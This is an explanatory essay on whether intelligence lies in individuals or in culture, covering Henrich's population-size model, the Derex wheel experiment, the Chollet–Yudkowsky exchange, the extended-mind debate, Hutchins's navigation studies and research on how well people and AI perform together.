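Henrich proposed in 2004 that a population needs to be above a certain size to keep its difficult skills. In his model, everybody in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most of them do worse, but occasionally somebody does better. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N).$$

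Here $N$ is the number of people who share the skill, $\alpha$ is how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy, $\beta$ is how much learners vary, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant, about 0.577. If $\beta$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 7, a population of 4,000 gains 1.9 points of skill in each generation, while a population of 400 loses 0.4. The break-even point is about 620 people, or about 31 for an easier skill with an $\alpha$ of 4. A population that falls from 4,000 to 400 should therefore keep its easy skills and gradually lose its hard ones.

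This model of shared knowledge still relies on individual ability, because all the improvement comes from exceptional learners who do better than the person they copied. A large population helps because it is more likely to include such a learner.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that the islanders' technology slowly declined after that. Henrich used the model to argue that it declined because the Tasmanians had too few people to learn from.

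Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the explanation and the model. Bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, probably about 4,000 years ago. Making one takes little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Yet the Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and necklaces of pierced shells, which all seem harder to make. If they had stopped making bone points because the skill was too difficult for a small population, they should have lost these other skills first.

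This is a serious problem for Henrich's account of Tasmania. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later in 2016 in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, where they deferred the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on that evidence.

Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people in small societies seek out the best teacher, since most seem to learn mainly from their parents. If children copied only their parents, the model would produce no link between population and skill. Henrich and colleagues reply that the original paper already allowed for this. If people copy the best person a fraction $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise, the average change becomes

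$$\Delta \bar z = p\,[-\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)].$$

With $p$ at 5%, skills grow or decline only a twentieth as fast, but the break-even population stays the same. The link disappears only if $p$ is zero. Henrich and colleagues say $p$ is above zero because people often learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is clearly better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters.

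Another objection, harder to answer with algebra, is that the model treats a learner's skill as fixed, when people can practise more. A population that lost its best net-makers might spend longer learning to make nets, or accept catching 90 fish a day instead of 100.

The evidence from other places is mixed. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten societies in Oceania at about the time of early European contact. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, and their tools had more parts. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But Yap had 43 kinds with fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had only 19 with about 8,000.

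Mark Collard, one of the critics, had found a similar pattern. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues reported that larger populations had more tools, and more complex ones, across 40 farming and herding groups. But when Vaesen and colleagues looked for studies that had also considered other explanations, they found eight, and only these two supported the theory. Four of the others linked complex tools only to environmental risk, such as the danger of food running out. Dwight Read, in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012), also concluded that data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania did not support Henrich's model.

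Henrich and colleagues think that many of these studies counted the wrong people. The theory depends on how many people share information, and a band of 200 that trades and marries widely may learn from thousands. Some historical evidence suggests that contact matters. Henrich told Harvard Magazine that innovation rose in Britain after 1840, when anybody could post a letter for a penny, and fell in the United States when Prohibition closed the saloons where people had exchanged ideas. But the reply makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can't easily count the people who shared information in the past. That number may be larger or smaller than the population. According to *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, it falls substantially when many people copy the same person.

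Experiments have also produced conflicting results. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people play a computer game in which they made arrowheads and fishing nets, and larger groups were better at keeping and improving the more complicated design. In 2019 Nicolas Fay and colleagues had 543 people make paper planes, some after seeing planes by one earlier participant and others after seeing planes by two or four. The planes improved over successive participants only when people saw one person's planes. The extra planes may have been too much to keep in mind. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues accept that larger populations might have done better if people could have chosen whom to learn from, but say this needs more evidence.

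Even a firm link between population and technology would be weak evidence of how general any one person is, because a larger society can also have more specialists. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither of the two supportive studies allowed for this. If one islander makes the nets and another builds the canoes, each may have fewer skills than a person in a society where everyone does everything, even though their society has more skills in total.

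### A wheel that people improved without understanding

In 2019 Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it better. They used a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that people could set at any of 12 positions, so there were $12^4 = 20{,}736$ possible arrangements.

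The speed of such a wheel depends on its moment of inertia, or how hard it is to set spinning, and on where its centre of mass starts. The moment of inertia is lower when the weights are near the axle, and a wheel that is heavier in the right place accelerates faster at the start. The fastest wheels combine both advantages.

The participants, students in France, worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster and then passed on their last two designs, with the results, to the next person. Their pay depended partly on how well that person did. After the five attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. Five pairs tested whether they understood inertia, and the other five whether they understood the centre of mass.

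| | First person in the chain | Fifth person | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt (metres an hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 | about 154 |
| Roughly how long the wheel took to roll one metre | 29 seconds | 25 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Average score for understanding, out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 | 10 |

The wheels closed about 70% of the gap between the first students' speed and the fastest possible speed, but the last students in the chain understood the wheel no better than the first.

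In another 14 chains, people could also write down a theory and pass it on, but this made little difference to the wheels' speed. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 15 got one about inertia, 17 got one about the centre of mass, and only 6 got one that covered both. The other 18 got irrelevant theories. Those who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built balanced wheels with the weights close to the axle. They understood inertia better than people who had received no theory, but understood the centre of mass worse. The reverse happened with theories about the centre of mass. Inheriting a partly correct theory seems to have stopped people from trying the designs from which they could have learned the rest.

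The experiment shows that a good design doesn't prove that its makers understood it, but this doesn't mean their intelligence was unimportant. The students didn't choose wheels at random. Their wheels tended to have the centre of mass in the middle or towards the upper right, where it gave a better start. Someone choosing at random from the 20,736 possible wheels would probably have done much worse.

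It also doesn't show that a chain does better than one person, because each chain's five members had 25 attempts between them and nobody had 25 attempts alone. Fay and colleagues made this kind of comparison with paper planes, and found that people who kept making planes by themselves improved about as much as chains in which each person learned from one other person.

François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the wheel experiment in 2021 and found that people's understanding did improve along with the wheel. The two results may differ because of details such as how researchers measured understanding. They suggest that a device can improve without better understanding, but not that technology usually develops this way.

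### The case for individual reasoning

Stout and Hecht (2017) distinguish two explanations of human culture. In the first, individuals became more intelligent, so they could invent more and master harder skills. In the second, humans became unusually good at copying one another accurately, so they kept earlier improvements.

The psychologist Steven Pinker favours a version of the first. He argued in 2010 that humans live in a "cognitive niche", an idea he took from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Plants and animals slowly evolve defences such as shells, poisons and speed, but people can work out a way round a defence within a lifetime, by making a trap or cooking out a poison. Trackers in the Kalahari, for example, infer from faint marks where an animal was going and what condition it was in, though no two trails are the same. Pinker thinks people do this together. In his account, reasoning,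 cooperation and language evolved together because each makes the others more useful. Reasoning, for instance, is more useful when people can trade their discoveries.

Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argued in 2020 that researchers had neglected technical reasoning, the ability to think about what objects and materials will do. Some experiments support their argument. In 2009 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found that chains of people improved paper planes even when they saw only finished planes. They couldn't watch anyone make a plane or ask for advice, so they had to work out for themselves how to make one. In another study, Osiurak and colleagues found that people's ability to reason about physical things predicted success in a tool-making chain better than their social abilities did.

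Preparing cassava and folding paper planes may be different kinds of problem. Someone who folds a plane badly finds out in seconds, so their own reasoning can help a lot, but a cook who skips a step in preparing cassava may not find out for years, so careful copying is safer. In *From individual cognition to populational culture*, Vaesen (2012) also took a mixed view, maintaining that human tool use is evidence of greater individual ability but conceding that this ability doesn't fully explain cumulative culture.

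### Is accumulation unique to humans?

The claim that cumulative culture is what makes humans different has become harder to maintain, because there is some evidence of it in other animals. In 2017 Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro had pigeons fly home in pairs, and regularly replaced the more experienced bird with one that didn't know the route. Over several of these "generations", the routes became more direct than those of birds that always flew alone or with the same partner. As with the wheel, the routes improved although there is no reason to think any pigeon understood how.

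Other animals can also learn things from one another that they apparently can't discover alone. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that they could open only by pushing one tab and then another. None of them worked it out alone, even over 24 days. The researchers trained some bees by adding a reward for the first step, and a few other bees then learned the whole sequence from them without that reward. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported a similar result in chimpanzees the same year. Humans designed the boxes and trained the first animals, so these studies don't show bees or chimpanzees building up techniques over generations.

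Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman think human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. People can pass on recipes, laws, proofs, jokes and ways of inventing more of these things, while pigeons pass on routes and ants pass on fungus. Morgan and Feldman concluded in 2024 that neither accumulation nor accurate copying makes human culture special. A young leafcutter ant queen, for example, takes some of her mother's fungus to start a new colony. Ants have done this for millions of years, and their fungus has become quite different from wild fungus.

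They suggest that the reason may be how individuals think. To make porridge, a person has to find a pan, measure the oats and heat the milk, while keeping track of how each step serves the final goal. Other animals may not be able to hold long sequences of goals within goals, in which case their cultures can only improve things they could already do. If this hypothesis is right, the open-endedness of human culture is evidence of something general in individual people, even though nobody could have produced the culture alone.

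### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the chimpanzee

Chollet brought culture into the debate about AI with *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). An intelligence explosion would happen if an AI system designed a better one, which designed a better one still, until the systems were far beyond human ability. Chollet thought people who expected this were wrong to locate intelligence in a single brain. He wrote that a "smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape". A gifted person 10,000 years ago couldn't read, and probably knew one language with fewer than 5,000 words. In Chollet's view, most of what people now call human intelligence is in the books, tools, mathematics and institutions of civilisation.

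Around 2009, the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials, starting with iron ore. His attempt illustrates how much a person's abilities depend on what other people know and can do. It took him nine months and cost more than a thousand pounds, although he had bought a toaster from a shop for less than four pounds. The one he made worked for a few seconds before it began to melt.

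Yudkowsky replied to Chollet's essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Chollet had said that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, other individuals and an environment. Yudkowsky answered, "True of chimps; didn't stop humans from being much smarter than chimps." Everyone depends on their surroundings, but that doesn't make all brains equally able to use them.

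Researchers have also tested what happens when a chimpanzee grows up with human culture. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising an infant chimpanzee, Gua, with their baby son, and continued for nine months. Gua was ahead of the boy in some ways at first, but never learned to talk. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising another chimpanzee, Viki, at home. After years of training she could say about four words, none of them clearly. Chimpanzees' mouths and throats are badly suited to speech, and some later did much better with signs, including Washoe, who learned more than a hundred. But no chimpanzee has learned to read a textbook or become an engineer, though many have lived among people who could teach them.

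So culture isn't sufficient, and individual humans must have something that chimpanzees lack. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum post, suggests that this might be an inborn capacity for complex language rather than a greater ability to solve new problems, and that humans might be only slightly more intelligent than other primates in other ways. Accumulated knowledge would then account for most of the gap. The experiments with Gua and Viki can't rule this out, because a chimpanzee without language can't benefit much from schooling.

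Chollet's evidence that culture is *necessary* also has weaknesses. He cited children who grew up in the wild and could no longer learn language or normal behaviour. Most of these stories are poorly documented, and some of the children may have had disabilities from birth. The best-studied comparable case is Genie, an American girl whose father kept her isolated until she was 13. She never fully learned a language, but she had also been severely abused, so nobody can tell how much of the harm came from the lack of language.

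Yudkowsky made another objection to this evidence. A visual cortex needs light to develop properly, but that doesn't mean the information needed for seeing is stored in the light. Because light was always there, evolution could build a visual system that relied on it. Children have likewise always grown up among other people, so their minds may need company to develop even if much of their ability comes from their genes.

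Deaf children in Nicaragua offer better evidence about what people can create when they inherit less. Before the late 1970s, most of them had little contact with one another and no shared sign language. When a new school in Managua brought many of them together, they began to create a sign language. Younger children who joined later made it more systematic. In 2004, Ann Senghas and colleagues asked signers to describe events such as something rolling down a hill. The first group to attend the school often used one movement that showed rolling and descending together. Those who arrived later more often used separate signs for "roll" and "descend", which they could combine with other signs.

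No one had taught the children this language, so they must have already had some of the ability to create it. But creating it took a community and more than one intake of pupils. Deaf children who grow up without other signers usually invent gestures with some structure, but not a full language. The case partly supports both sides, because human children can produce culture as well as absorb it, but one child can't produce much of it alone.

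If ability depends on both brains and culture, there may be no answer to how much comes from each, just as there is no answer to how much of a field's area comes from its length. Chollet is right that a modern engineer without civilisation could do very little engineering, and Yudkowsky is right that a chimpanzee with civilisation can do none. Chollet's further conclusion, that a better brain wouldn't make much difference, doesn't follow from either fact. Yudkowsky gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game after three days of playing against itself. People had supplied its computers and the rules, but it didn't need to study games they had played. This shows that a single learner can sometimes replace a large store of culture, at least when it can practise millions of times and always gets a clear result.

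### One intelligence or a store?

The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger (2026) argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that comparing AI with single people is a "category error", because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. On this view, when an AI system passes an exam, it is being compared with a kind of intelligence that never works alone.

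Rodriguez Louro and Rodger are right that beating one person isn't the same as beating humanity, but the comparison with one person is still meaningful. An employer choosing between a translator and a translation program wants to know which translates better, and it doesn't matter that both learned from other people. They also say that AI systems work in isolation and do not cooperate, although developers were already running teams of AI systems that divided up work and checked one another's results.

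Their point about languages has a similar problem. They note that about 80% of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so AI systems learn from a small part of humanity. This is a real limit, but hardly anyone speaks even ten languages. If narrow experience counts against AI systems, it counts more heavily against each individual person, and only humanity as a whole does better than AI by this measure.

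Human cultures also raise the question of whether humanity as a whole is an intelligence. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) reads Henrich as saying that the collective brain, rather than the individual mind, adapts intelligently. The alternative is that a culture only stores knowledge, like a library, and the people who use it do all the thinking.

The store view fits the Polar Inuit, whose knowledge of kayaks disappeared with the people who had it, but it fits the wheel experiment less well. No student contributed an understanding of the best wheel, yet the chain came close to finding that wheel. Together, the five students carried out a search in which each kept what had worked and changed a little of the rest. Natural selection works in a similar way and has produced eyes and wings, but few people would call it intelligent. Anyone who calls a culture intelligent because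 it finds good designs should explain why evolution isn't intelligent too.

One possible difference is having goals, which Legg and Hutter's definition requires. Derex's chains had a goal because the researchers paid them to make the wheel faster. A whole culture usually has no single aim, and many of its members want opposite things. Yudkowsky thinks that if something behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, it matters little whether we call it one agent or a hundred. By that test, people sometimes form one agent for a particular task. In 1999 thousands of people, advised by strong players, played a game of chess against Garry Kasparov by discussing and voting on each move. They had one goal and acted as one player, but Kasparov won. Both sides could draw on the same centuries of chess knowledge, so that knowledge alone can't explain the result.

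A culture's search for better practices also works only when people can tell which version is better, or at least benefit from it in some way. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea used to eat their dead relatives as part of mourning, and this spread kuru, a fatal brain disease. Symptoms could take decades to appear, so the custom continued while the disease killed more than two thousand people. Medical researchers eventually worked out the connection by comparing families, studying the custom and infecting chimpanzees with material from patients' brains. They relied on much inherited science, but individuals had to think of a cause that nobody could see and find a way to test it.

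## People working with tools and AI

Cultures hand down tools as well as knowledge, and tools make it harder to say who has an ability. For example, a person might need a calculator to multiply ten-digit numbers. If we credit her with everything she can do with it, people look far more general than they are without equipment. But crediting only the calculator also seems wrong, since someone had to choose the numbers and know what to do with the answer.

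### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a tool can be part of its user's mind. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees takes about a second in one's head but about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen just to see whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers say we would call this turning thinking if a brain implant did it, and they see no good reason to call it something else just because it happens on a screen.

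Their best-known case is about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

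Clark and Chalmers don't count every tool a person uses as part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it whenever it is relevant, can easily find the information in it, and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the address down because he believed it at the time, though they are less sure that this matters. They thought the Internet would usually fail this test, and an AI model probably fails it too. Its answers are easy to get, but the user has often never seen them before, and a sensible user checks the important ones.

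Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, mock this view with a riddle: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They object that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of that mind. Nerves connect to muscles and make them contract, but the nerves aren't part of the muscles. Showing that the notebook is part of Otto's mind would require showing that the right kind of process goes on in it. They suggest that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas ink on a page means something only because people have agreed on what words mean. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

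In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher deny that the main argument for extended minds makes this mistake. Clark and Chalmers don't rely on the connection alone, since they also say the notebook does the job of a memory. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether doing the same job is enough to make the notebook part of the mind.

Whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind matters less for generality than it might seem. Everyone agrees that he can find the museum with it and can't without it, so the dispute is over whether to call the ability his own. If paper can be part of a mind, people who are Turing-complete with endless paper could count that power as their own, but they still couldn't do any more with paper than before. And Otto's notebook only lets him do something that Inga can do without one.

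### Fixing a ship's position

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on US Navy ships and treated the navigation team and its instruments as one computing system. Near land, a team of about five people plotted the ship's position every few minutes. Some sighted landmarks from the sides of the bridge and read off their directions. Others recorded the directions and drew a line from each landmark on a chart, and the ship was where the lines crossed. No one needed to see both the landmarks and the chart. The crew and the instruments together worked out a position that no member had worked out alone.

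This doesn't mean that no member *could* have done so. In open water, one person usually does all the steps. Near land, the ship needs a new position so often that one person may not keep up, so the team's advantage is mostly speed. But Hutchins warned that groups don't always do better than individuals. He found in computer simulations that more communication doesn't always help. Similarly, real groups can lose through discussion what their members know separately.

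Hutchins also questioned the common idea that tools amplify their users' abilities. In a passage quoted in McCarty's *cognitive prosthetics, expert systems*, Hutchins calls this an illusion that comes from looking at the product of the work and ignoring how people do it. To work out a ship's speed from the distance it has covered using pencil and paper, a navigator has to remember the formula, convert yards to nautical miles and minutes to hours, and divide. With a nautical slide rule, the navigator lines up the distance and the time and reads off the speed. The slide rule replaces the arithmetic with lining up marks, which people find easy, but it doesn't improve the navigator's arithmetic.

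If this is how tools work, they can greatly increase the number of tasks a person can complete without broadening the person's own abilities. They also help only if the user can do the parts of the task that the tool doesn't. A slide rule is no use to someone who can't read the scale, and an AI model may be little use to someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a ship's crew whose gyrocompass broke down as they were entering harbour. The gyrocompass had given them true directions automatically. Without it, they had to add four numbers for each landmark: the heading on the magnetic compass, two corrections for that compass's errors, and the landmark's direction relative to the ship. For three landmarks, this takes nine additions. But the first three numbers are the same for every landmark, so a crew that adds those up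 once needs only five additions.

After a chaotic period, the team settled into an efficient way of dividing the work. Hutchins argued that nobody had planned some important parts of it. In his account, individuals adapted to what their own part of the job seemed to require, and the team arrived at the solution before any of its members recognised it. Similarly, the students in Derex's study improved a wheel without understanding it. But Hutchins described only one incident, and a navigator with a few quiet minutes could probably have worked out the same arrangement.

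Many tools also rely on other people's work. Michael Nielsen (*Why Augmenting Collective Intelligence is Easier than Augmenting Individual Intelligence*) wrote that he would sooner give up his calculator than Google. Someone searching alone still relies on the links that many people have made between web pages. An AI model relies on other people even more, because it has learned from an enormous amount of their writing. Someone who uses one is an aided individual, but much of the aid comes from the same culture that everyone else draws on.

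### Do people and AI do better together?

Thomas Malone, founder of the Center for Collective Intelligence at MIT, wrote in his 2018 book *Superminds* that people could supply the general intelligence and machines could supply specialised abilities that people lack. Together, he thought, they could act more intelligently than any person, group or computer had before.

He later helped to test this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone.

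The results varied with the task and, even more, with who was better alone. When people had to choose between set options, combining them with AI led to a loss of 0.27. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, there was a gain of 0.19, though there were few such experiments and the gain could be due to chance. The combination beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

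Two tasks from one of the studies show the difference. The last column gives the score a person and an AI would get as a pair if a right answer from either one counted and their mistakes were unrelated.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Pooled pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

People got most of the possible benefit with birds, but with hotel reviews they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

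Their analysis required scores for people alone and AI alone, so it left out tasks that neither can do without the other. Those tasks would best show that a combination is more general than its parts.

The experiments also mostly used older AI systems that sort things into categories, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since done a similar analysis of generative AI, which produces text and images, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 at each stage. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most researchers hadn't tested the AI by itself.

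Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it presumably doesn't cover the newest models. Stronger models could well make the shortfall larger, since in the earlier analysis people mostly reduced performance where the AI was better than they were.

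Some combinations of people and AI do better than either alone, however. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people got 55.5% right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 71%, and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 39%. People who could talk to GPT-4o improved by an estimated 24 percentage points and did better than GPT-4o alone. Even the weaker model improved people's results by 16 points. AI help also improved people's results on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself, which suggests they weren't just copying its answers.

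Riedl and Weidmann compared this with an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people did other tasks. Some saw an AI's recommendation with an explanation, but couldn't reply to it. Wherever the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who had none. Being able to question an AI may therefore make a large difference, although the tasks and the AI systems also differed.

Skill at working with AI was also partly separate from skill at working alone. People who were better at inferring what information the AI had did better with it, but were no better at solving problems without it. The range of tasks a person can do with a tool therefore depends on their skill at working with it, as well as on what the person and the tool can each do alone. This skill may add less with the strongest current models, because they will get fewer questions wrong.

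### Working outside one's own field

Doing better at one task doesn't make somebody more general. Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied breadth more directly in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In 2024 they randomly assigned 791 employees to work for a day alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool that used GPT-4, and 776 provided complete data. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants proposed solutions to real problems in their own part of the business, and experts rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

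| Who wrote the proposal | Quality compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared, and the more balanced proposals were no worse. AI also helped employees who didn't regularly develop products. Working alone with it, they did about as well as pairs that included someone who did this work regularly.

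This is good evidence that AI helped people work outside their specialism, at least when writing proposals. But the participants did only one kind of task. A marketing manager who proposes a new lining for a nappy hasn't shown that she could make it, or test whether it irritates the skin. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also didn't test the AI alone. In many proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the AI, so the AI might have done about as well without a person.

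Some signs suggest that the people contributed more than this. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop, so choosing at random would have picked the best one 20% of the time. Pairs without AI picked it about 50% of the time, and people with AI about 37%. The AI users still ended up with better ideas, because the ideas they chose from were better. Pairs with AI were also the most likely to write a proposal in the top tenth. About 15% did, compared with 6% of individuals without AI, though their lead over individuals *with* AI was small enough that it might be chance.

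### A letter from 1809

In 2026 Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to decipher a letter to one of Napoleon's generals that had gone unread for more than 200 years. Its two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters gave the positions of French and allied troops. The model broke the cipher in six hours, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

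Church told AFP that he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. He contributed by taking on a problem that others had left alone, giving it to the model and checking the result. He spent some evenings going over the solution and then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. Church thinks AI mostly brings "persistence".

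The model clearly extended what Church could do, but it added much less to what people as a whole could do. Experts already had methods for ciphers like this one, and might have solved it by hand within weeks. Church said that historians had more important problems to solve. A tool can therefore make one person more general by supplying an ability that other people already have, without adding to what humanity can do.

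But a large enough saving of time can make new things possible for everyone. The same report describes a project that uses AI to transcribe 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts. A scholar transcribing 20 pages every day would need almost 1,400 years. People could always read these pages one at a time, but searching all of them for links between people and places was never practical.

Ciphers suit this kind of partnership because a solution is much easier to check than to find. A wrong solution to a long message usually produces nonsense instead of sentences that make sense. Even so, Church turned to an expert. A medical diagnosis or an economic forecast can sound sensible and still be wrong, so someone with as little background as Church would find it much harder to tell whether the AI had succeeded.

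### Can a tool make someone less general?

A tool can reduce what people can do if they don't know when to ignore it, or if they lose abilities they had without it. Otherwise, they can always put it away, so somebody who buys a calculator can still do everything they could do before, and some other things as well.

People often trust a tool when they shouldn't. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. The researchers designed one problem so that the AI would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60–70% of those with AI. Some of the consultants who failed with AI could presumably have solved the problem without it.

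People also find it hard to tell whether a tool is helping. In 2025 the research organisation METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people's judgement of them may not have. Learning from results might help. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found tentative signs that people combine better with AI when they get feedback they can learn from.

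People can also mistake access to information for knowledge. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked people questions such as how a zip works. Some searched for the explanations online and others didn't. Everybody then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, even when their searches had found nothing useful.

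Clark and Chalmers's thesis suggests a defence of these people. If the Internet were part of their minds, they would be right to count what it contains as their own knowledge. But Fisher and colleagues also asked people to choose the brain scan that would look most like their own while answering, and the searchers chose scans with more activity. They seem to have thought the knowledge was in their heads. Tools don't always have this effect. The Procter & Gamble employees who used AI were less likely than those working alone without it to expect their proposals to be among the best.

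Relying on a tool can also stop people from learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey mathematics problems to practise. Pupils with an ordinary AI chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the drop in exam scores. Whether the ordinary chatbot left pupils worse off overall depends on how often they will have to do mathematics without it.

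Yampolskiy argues that as AI becomes more advanced, a person combined with it will become "a useless bottleneck" and will eventually lose control, even if nobody explicitly takes it away. His reasoning is that a person adds nothing to an AI that can do everything the person can.

A person can slow a job down even while contributing to it. Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of them spent on checking. If an AI does the other nine hours instantly and a person still does the checking, the job takes an hour. Improving the AI further can't shorten the job, so the only way to save more time is to check less.

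In 2005 two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to win an online chess tournament against opponents who included grandmasters with computers. The amateurs were very good at deciding which program to trust and what to have it examine. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is much more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one.

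Chess is one task, but most jobs have many parts. A person can be useful without being better than the AI overall, as long as they are better at some part the job needs. This may be why dividing the work seems to help. Yampolskiy's conclusion follows only when no such part is left. A person and an AI could then still do more kinds of task together than any earlier pair, but only because of what the AI could do alone. A company might keep the person to approve the results for legal or safety reasons, but the pair's success would no longer be evidence that people are generally intelligent.

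## Whether generality is a matter of degree or a difference in kind

A person with an AI model can usually do more kinds of task than the same person alone, and a good team can do more than most of its members. If generality comes in degrees, these gains are steps along a scale that also includes mice, calculators and civilisations. If it is a difference in kind, some minds have a capacity that others lack, and an ordinary person might have it while a program that easily beats her at chess does not.

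### Chollet's spectrum

Chollet made the case for degree in 2019 by sorting systems according to how much novelty they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game never meets anything new, so it doesn't generalise at all. Beyond that, he described four levels:

- Local generalisation is coping with new examples of a familiar task. A program that has learned from photographs of cats and dogs can label photographs it has never seen.
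- Broad generalisation is coping with situations that nobody foresaw, within a wide family of related tasks. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee would be an example.
- Extreme generalisation is coping with entirely new tasks that resemble earlier ones only in abstract ways. In 2019 he thought that humans, and possibly some other animals, were the only examples.
- Universality would extend this beyond the range of human experience.

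People are far along this spectrum but not at the end of it. The levels describe what a system can do, not how it does it, so they leave open whether moving up takes more of the same mechanisms or a new one. A system's level also depends on what is new to it. If an AI model was trained on much of the internet, its training data may already include something close to a puzzle that its user has just made up.

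### Three profiles

In 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued against measuring intelligence on a single scale. He thought that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. For example, a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do.

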